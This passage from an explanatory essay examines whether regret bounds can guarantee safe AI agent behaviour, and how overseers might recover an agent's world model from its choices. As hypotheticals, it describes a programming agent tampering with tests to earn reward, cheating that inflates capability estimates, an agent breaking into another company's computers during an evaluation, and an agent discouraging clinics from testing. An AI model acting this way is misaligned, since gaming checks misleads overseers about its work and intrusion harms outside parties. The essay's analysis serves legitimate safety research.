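If the score is wrong, a tighter bound can make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose a programming agent earns 1 point whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. Honest work passes on 70 percent of tasks, and tampering with the tests passes on 95 percent. The policy with the highest expected score always tampers, so each honest attempt has an expected regret of 0.25. With k = 2 options and n = 10,000 tasks, the bandit regret bound √(2kn) is 200. An agent that satisfies this bound can work honestly on at most 800 tasks on average, so it must tamper with the tests on at least 92 percent of tasks.

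The choice of score also affects how capable an agent appears. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When a model cheats on some tasks, its estimated horizon is longer if those attempts count as successes rather than failures. If a regret bound used a score that counts cheating as success, those attempts would count as full successes there too.

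An agent might also cause harm outside a test while trying to score well on it. For example, during a security evaluation, it could break into another company's computers to find out how the evaluation is scored.

A regret bound could exclude goal misgeneralization like the CoinRun agent's if it covered the levels where the coin moves, because the agent scores badly there by the original reward. But a bound on the reward the designers wrote down can't exclude the programmer's cheating, however many environments it covers, because the cheating programmer scores well by that reward.

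A correct score may also be hard to define. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that standard theory calculates rewards from what an agent observes, although we can care about things it doesn't observe, such as how many people have malaria. If a health agency rewarded an agent for reducing the number of cases that clinics report, the agent could achieve almost zero regret by discouraging clinics from testing. Rewarding it for reducing the expected number of actual cases, given its observations, would be better, but a guarantee about that expectation may not hold for the actual number of cases.

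Kosoy treats tampering with the reward as a kind of trap, so an adviser who never tampers would teach the agent not to. This could work for forms of tampering that the adviser recognizes. But the delegation theorem assumes that the reward depends correctly on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover cases where the adviser and the score are wrong about the same thing.

### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

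An overseer can also use a regret bound to infer something about what an agent has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who observes how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. The agent's policy must therefore contain this information, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

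Suppose an overseer wants to know how often pressing a button starts a machine. The overseer asks the agent to press the button 100 times and achieve one of two results, at most r starts or more than r. The agent's first action has to show which result it is aiming for. If the button works 30 percent of the time, an optimal agent will aim for "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. The overseer repeats the request with different values of r, and the agent's choice changes at around r = 30.

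An agent with some regret may choose wrongly when the two results are almost equally likely, so the estimate has an error. The theorem covers agents whose chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for all goals with up to n steps in sequence. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

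√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. With goals a hundred times as long, it falls to about 0.007. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

Rare events are harder to recover. If an event has a probability of one in 1,000, the error with n = 101 can be as large as 0.0047, so the overseer couldn't distinguish it from an impossible event. By the same formula, estimating its probability to within half its true value would take goals of nearly 9,000 steps. If a maintenance job corrupts a company's database once in 1,000 runs, that risk could therefore be missing from the recovered model even though the agent satisfies its regret bound.

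Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve in the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent observes it fully and follows a deterministic policy. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes traps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with stochastic policies, though with less accurate estimates, and to some partially observed environments. However, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from its choices.

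Real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's requirement for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But their average regret was low, and the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

An overseer could use a recovered model to simulate an agent's plan and look for harmful consequences before allowing it. This would be especially useful if the agent understood its environment better than the overseer did. Recovering the model requires only the agent's choices, so an outside auditor could do it without access to the network's weights. The overseer could also compare the model with independent measurements to find where the agent is wrong about the world.

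The number of questions needed would be a serious obstacle. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so asking up to 100 questions about each could take 200,000 in total. A workplace described by only 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. Richens and colleagues leave the search for scalable methods to future work.

The recovered model also describes the environment, not what the agent is trying to do in it. To recover the model, the overseer has to assume that the agent is pursuing the goals in the questions. If an agent trained like the one in CoinRun always moves right whatever goal it receives, the overseer can't infer the odds from its choices and may recover a false model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent that ignores the stated goals doesn't have low regret on them. So the overseer must establish that the agent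 is pursuing them before relying on the model.

The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can have a good regret bound for a wide range of long tasks there, because its choices would reveal a model of that part. This limit also applies to an agent trained by gradient descent. For such tasks, it would have to keep learning after deployment, and it could learn only as fast as it could safely experiment.
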